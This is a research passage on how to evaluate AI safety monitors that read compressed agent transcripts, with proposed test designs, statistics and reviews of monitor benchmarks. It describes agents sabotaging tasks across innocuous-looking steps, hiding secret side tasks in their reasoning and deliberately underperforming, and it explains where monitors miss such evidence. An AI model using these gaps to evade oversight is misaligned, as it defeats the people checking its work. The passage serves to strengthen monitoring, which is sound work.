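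No evaluator can recover evidence that filtering removes. In one test in *trajectory-judge*, a model saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model received the same text for a bad run as for its clean counterpart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the bad runs, depending on the fault type, but it flagged their clean counterparts just as often.

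Compressing a transcript keeps conflicting statements in the same text and moves them closer together. At half the original length, statements that were 40,000 tokens apart are about 20,000 apart. This could help if the monitor misses inconsistencies because the statements are far apart, but it still has to find them among nearly as many other facts. It also helps only if both statements remain after compression. *Governance Decay* (2026), which studies agents rather than monitors, separately checks whether a compressed history still contains the agent's constraints and whether the agent then breaks them. A similar check on a monitor's input would show whether the monitor missed an inconsistency because compression removed the evidence or because it misjudged evidence that was still there.

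Each chunk can also return the information needed to combine its results with those of the other chunks. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The system can always find it if every chunk returns its two smallest numbers, but may miss it if each returns only its second-smallest. For the file-server rule, each chunk could return every file the agent deleted and every file in /archive, and a program could then compare the two lists. It would find ledger_2019.db on both, however far apart the lines were in the transcript.

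This works because the rule determines in advance which facts to collect. It helps much less with sabotage spread over steps that each look harmless, such as shortening the backup period, silencing an alert and later deleting the originals. Unless someone had thought to collect all three kinds of change, the lists would leave out part of the evidence.

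## How to design a monitor evaluation that separates density from length

Compressing a transcript makes it both shorter and denser, so a tester can't tell from a monitor's score on compressed transcripts which change affected the score. A tester can separate the two effects by giving the monitor several versions of the same transcript. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that varies density for a monitor while holding length fixed, although three published tests come close.

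### The closest existing tests

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to read another model's reasoning and decide whether a described behaviour, such as sabotage, had shaped it. They had a second model shorten the reasoning while keeping the answer, the facts and the steps the answer depended on. The monitor's threshold stayed the same throughout. The scores below are the hit rate multiplied by the share of clean cases the monitor correctly passed, times 100.

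| Behaviour | Original reasoning | Compressed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 categories | 69.6 | 65.5 |
| Sabotage | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Privacy leaks | 76.0 | 68.5 |
| Hallucination | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Deception | 39.8 | 41.6 |

Compressing the reasoning lowered the monitor's score slightly on average but considerably on sabotage. Density may not be the cause, because the compressed reasoning was also shorter and no version restored the original length. Compression may also have removed evidence of sabotage. Yan and colleagues checked that each rewrite kept the answer and the key steps towards it, but a sign of sabotage could be in neither. The score also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A monitor with 80% hits and 10% false alarms scores 72, as does one with 90% hits and 20% false alarms.

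METR tried something similar with MALT, its collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. For the transcripts that show the agent's reasoning, a model rewrote the reasoning in four ways. One version summarized it in at most half the length, and another kept the original content and added irrelevant musings. Monitors did about as well on the rewrites as on the originals. But the rewrites left the agents' commands and results unchanged. Many agents in the set also announce their intentions with phrases like "I want to sabotage this task", which a summary of the key information would probably keep.

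In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in fewer tokens. A monitor then read the reasoning to judge whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer to a medical question. At the tightest length limit, the monitor's score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. The shorter reasoning often didn't mention the hint, so the monitor had less evidence. When the influence was a user's opinion, the monitor did about as well with reasoning that was 70% shorter.

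### Four versions of each transcript

The design proposed here starts from a transcript with a known list of facts. The numbers are only an example.

| Version | Content | Facts | Tokens | Facts per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary wording | 400 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Compressed | The same facts in terse wording | 400 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Padded | The compressed text and 10,000 tokens of filler | 400 | 20,000 | 20 |
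| Fact-rich | The compressed text and 400 more facts in terse wording | 800 | 20,000 | 40 |

In the file-server example, the original might include the text "result 140 is ledger_2019.db, which is in the folder /archive/finance". The other three versions would all have the line "#140 /archive/finance/ledger_2019.db". Because the evidence is worded identically in those three, any difference in the monitor's performance between them must come from the surrounding text.

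| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and padded | Facts, total length | Wording of the facts | Harm from packing facts tightly |
| Compressed and padded | Facts, wording | Length | Harm from length |
| Padded and fact-rich | Length, wording of the shared facts | Number of facts | Harm from information load |
| Original and compressed | Facts | Wording, length | Net effect of compression |

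The original and padded versions have equal load and length, so their average density is the same. But the facts in the padded version are in passages with 40 facts per 1,000 tokens, separated by filler. A tester therefore has to report both the average density of the whole transcript and the density of the passages that contain facts.

Routine progress messages make better filler than blank spaces or sentences that resemble the evidence. In Liu's experiments, blank spaces lowered accuracy more than neutral text of the same length, and sentences that resemble the evidence would compete with it. The messages should not be labeled as text to ignore. The tester should spread them through the transcript in blocks, so that the rule and the deletion are about as far apart as in the original. If all the filler came at the end, the padded version would be as long as the original, but the rule and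 the deletion would be only as far apart as in the compressed version.

The facts added to the fact-rich version should come from the same kind of work and create no new violations. Adding facts about the same files creates far more possible conflicts than adding facts about new files, so a tester can either keep the number of facts per file constant or build both kinds of version and compare them.

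Every version also needs a matching clean transcript without the violation, as in the pairs that Han and colleagues used. Here the clean transcript could place the ledger in /scratch instead of /archive, which would make the deletion legitimate. The tester should compress the transcript once and then swap that one word. If a model compressed the two transcripts separately, it might word them differently throughout, and a monitor could tell them apart by their wording without noticing the violation.

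### A separate change in complexity

Complexity is the number of relations a reader has to work out, and a tester can change it without adding tokens. In the harder form of the file-server transcript, the search result on line 140 gives the full path and the deletion command gives only the file name, so the monitor has to connect the rule, the search result and the deletion. In the easier form, the path and the file name are swapped, so the deletion command names /archive and the monitor only has to connect it with the rule. Both forms contain the same facts and tokens. A few other search results should also lack a path, so that line 140 doesn't stand out in the easier form.

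Compressing a transcript can reduce the number of connections the monitor has to make. If a model shortens "deleted ledger_2019.db" to "deleted archived ledger", the monitor no longer has to work out that the file is the archived ledger. The tester therefore has to check that each compressed transcript still requires as many connections as the original.

Four versions, two twins and two levels of complexity make 16 texts per item. With 200 items, each monitor reads 3,200 texts, or 56 million tokens, which would cost about $70 at $1.25 per million. Writing and checking the items will cost far more than running the monitors. If density hurts a monitor only when it has to combine several lines, the gap in performance between the original and padded versions should be larger at the higher level of complexity.

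### Checking the items

The compressed text has to keep both halves of the inconsistency, because losing one detail can greatly distort the result. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026), an agent's note contained a claim that a risky action was authorised, marked as unverified. When Hu removed the marking but kept the claim, the share of risky actions that the monitor approved rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Ordinary summarisers and memory compressors dropped the marking without being instructed to.

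Searching for the exact words doesn't reliably show whether compressed text has kept its meaning. Hu found that one compressor deleted the literal marker from 74% of its notes but lost its meaning in only 44%. Some notes kept a caveat without saying what it referred to. Two models graded each note by whether it preserved the claim's status, weakened it, lost it or left out the claim. A tester can grade the rule, the location and the deletion in the same way, and use only items in which all three keep their full meaning.

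The information can also survive in a form that a monitor doesn't use. When Hu switched to a better summariser, the summaries kept wording about verification 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions, compared with 0–4% when the marking was intact. So the tester should also check that a strong model that is not among the monitors under test can correctly answer direct questions about every version of an item, such as which folder ledger_2019.db was in and what the operator said about that folder.

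The monitors should get the same questions in separate calls, but their answers should not decide which items stay in the test. If dense text makes a monitor fail to recall the location in 15% of transcripts, dropping those items would remove the effect the tester wants to measure. The tester can instead report the answers alongside the verdicts.

Human reviewers should also be able to solve the items. A 20,000-token transcript takes about an hour to read, so they could read an excerpt with the three relevant lines and some of the lines around them. If they can't see the violation in the compressed excerpt, the compressor has probably damaged the meaning, even if a strong model still guesses correctly.

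Facts per 1,000 tokens and mean surprisal are enough to measure density itself. If a compressed text has twice the facts per token but four times the surprisal, any drop in the monitor's performance could come from strange spelling and grammar instead of density.

The items also need to rule out shortcuts. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They also included correct answers that cited the old standard as of a date when it was still current. In a pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so a test with only faulty answers would have made it look excellent. The equivalent here is a transcript in which the agent deletes a file from /archive with the records office's approval. A monitor that flags any deletion near the word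 "archive" would wrongly flag this one.

Shah and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 replaced standards when it had short descriptions of both documents, but only one when an incomplete record was added that listed the old standard as still in force. The sample is small, but it suggests that an omission in a summary can outweigh other evidence given to the monitor. Each call should therefore contain only one version of the transcript, rather than a summary alongside the full text.

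### Scoring each version

The tester should report hits and false alarms for every version, level of complexity and monitor. These invented results for one monitor show why:

| Version | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Compressed | 0.88 | 0.05 | 2.82 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Padded | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Fact-rich | 0.80 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

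The padded version shows that two effects nearly cancelled out. At equal length, the terse wording lowered the hit rate by ten points, and halving the length raised it by eight. An operator who tested only the original and compressed versions would see a two-point drop and conclude that density is harmless. That operator could then lose the benefit of shorter transcripts by using the saved space to fit twice as many steps into each one. The fact-rich version has the same hit rate as the padded one but more false alarms, so the monitor is worse at telling bad transcripts from clean ones.

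The tester should set the threshold using clean transcripts that appear nowhere else in the test. If the tester sets it on original transcripts and keeps it fixed, the results show what happens when an operator starts compressing transcripts without adjusting the monitor. A second analysis, with a new threshold for each version, shows how much of the lost performance an adjustment could recover. The tester should also report the AUC.

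A threshold based on few clean transcripts is imprecise. In a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST, METR gives agents a secret side task and sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of runs without a side task. With 120 such clean runs, only about six determine the threshold, so the actual false alarm rate could easily be from 2% to 9%. With 1,000 clean runs, the range would be about 4% to 6%.

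The evaluation also needs a rule for transcripts that a monitor can't process. METR gives a suspicion score of 0 to any transcript too long for the monitor, which affected 23% of the runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the four-version test, this rule would add misses only to the longer versions, exaggerating the harm from length. It is better to use transcripts that fit every monitor's context window. Shah and colleagues count an unreadable reply from the monitor as an error whether the answer being checked is faulty or correct, so a monitor can't gain by giving one.

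The evaluation should also check whether the monitor flags bad transcripts for the right reason. The tester can report the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flagged and the share in which it identified the forbidden deletion. If only the second share falls in dense text, the monitor still flags bad transcripts, but for the wrong reason.

Finally, the evaluation should report each monitor's results separately, because an average across monitors can hide a collapse like the one two models had in Xu's test of long sessions.

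### How many transcripts the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in hit rate from *p*₁ = 0.90 to *p*₂ = 0.80, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, the standard formula for the number of bad transcripts per condition is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 199$$

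Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 686 transcripts per condition. Testing whether density does more harm in the harder form than in the easier one takes roughly twice as many transcripts per cell as a simple comparison with an effect of the same size.

These numbers assume independent transcripts. Ten variations on one file-server story are not ten independent tests, because a monitor that misunderstands the story may fail on all of them. If *m* transcripts share a story and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* transcripts are worth about

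$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If an evaluation has 20 stories with ten transcripts each, and results from the same story have a correlation of 0.3, its 200 transcripts provide only as much information as about 54 independent ones. All the judgments in *Beyond Accuracy* came from only 19 tasks, so Chen and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by task. They estimated that labels cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds, with a 95% interval from 33% to 83%.

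Running a monitor several times on the same text doesn't add independent transcripts, but it shows how stable the verdicts are. In the same study, MiniMax-m2.5 gave different verdicts across three identical runs about 17% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time.

Using the same items in every version reduces the number needed. Suppose the monitor catches 14% of the violations only in the original wording and 4% only in the padded version. The catch rate still falls by ten points, but a paired test needs about 139 items instead of 199 per condition. The size of the reduction depends on how often the monitor's verdicts differ between versions, which the tester can estimate from a pilot.

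Showing that density does *not* matter takes more data, because a small test can miss a real difference. Han and colleagues decided in advance to call a difference in *J* flat only if its whole 95% interval lay within five points of zero. If the hit rate were 0.90 in both conditions, a test would need about 760 independent transcripts in each to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

False alarms need large samples as well. If a monitor raises none on *n* clean transcripts, the highest false alarm rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the solution to

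$$(1 - F)^n = 0.05$$

The chunked monitor raised no false alarms on 293 clean MALT transcripts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

### When bad transcripts are rare

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most transcripts inside a company are probably clean. Suppose one in 10,000 is bad and the monitor has a hit rate of 0.9. Among a million transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the clean ones:

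$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If compression raised the false alarm rate to 2% and left the hit rate unchanged, the number of flags would almost double, but *J* would fall only from 0.89 to 0.88. An operator therefore also needs to know how many flags each setting produces. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 33,000 clean transcripts with no false alarm, which is one reason to send flags to a second, more careful reviewer instead of relying on one monitor.

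Base rates also affect whether extra false alarms are worth accepting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues assume that half of the recommendations are wrong and calculate that the higher false alarm rate with a detailed account is worth accepting only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 recommendations were wrong, a miss would have to be about 150,000 times as bad.

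### Existing sets of transcripts

A tester could draw on three existing resources:

| | MALT | AutoMonitor-Bench | SHUSHCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to at least 150,000 tokens | Mostly tens to several thousand tokens | Too long for some older monitors |
| Bad examples | Cheating on a task, or deliberately doing badly | Safety violations, bias towards a suggested answer, exploiting loopholes | A secret side task |
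| Labels | People reviewed every bad run | Taken from existing data, known answers or two experts | Known from the agent's instructions |
| Realism | Real agent runs, but prompts caused most of the bad behaviour | Mostly short responses to prepared requests | Real agent runs with artificial side tasks |
| Clean controls | 1,014 reviewed and 8,229 unreviewed runs | One for each bad example | Runs with only the main task |

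MALT has the most realistic long transcripts, but its unreviewed runs are unsuitable for measuring false alarms. METR estimates that 6% of them have the wrong label, so even a perfect monitor would appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6%. The 1,014 reviewed runs avoid this problem, and a monitor that flags none of them would have an upper bound of about 0.3% on its false alarm rate. Natural misbehaviour is scarce, with 103 unprompted examples of cheating, and all the prompted examples come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

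AutoMonitor-Bench has the best balance of bad and clean examples. But Yang and colleagues paired whole responses that can differ in length, wording and quality, so compression may affect the two responses in a pair differently. The set includes 438 pairs about exploiting loopholes, enough to detect a ten-point drop in the hit rate but not a five-point one. The texts are short enough for people to check each item in full before and after compression.

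SHUSHCAST comes closest to testing whether a monitor can catch an agent that hides what it is doing, but it has only six main tasks and nine side tasks. Some side tasks are also nearly invisible, since an agent can solve a puzzle in its hidden reasoning and write down a single number. METR has twice corrected its figures on how much seeing GPT-5's reasoning helps monitors. It first reported an average catch rate of 39% without the reasoning and 92% with it. The first correction changed these rates to 30% and 88%, and the second, in July 2026, changed them to 52% and 80%, which roughly halved the apparent benefit. Publishing the counts for every cell makes errors like these easier for outsiders to find.

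None of the three can serve as a density test without changes, because none includes twin transcripts that differ in a single fault or a list of the facts in each transcript. The main test therefore needs purpose-written transcripts. A smaller follow-up could plant the same kinds of inconsistency in MALT's reviewed clean runs, then compress the runs, to see whether the results hold for real agent output.
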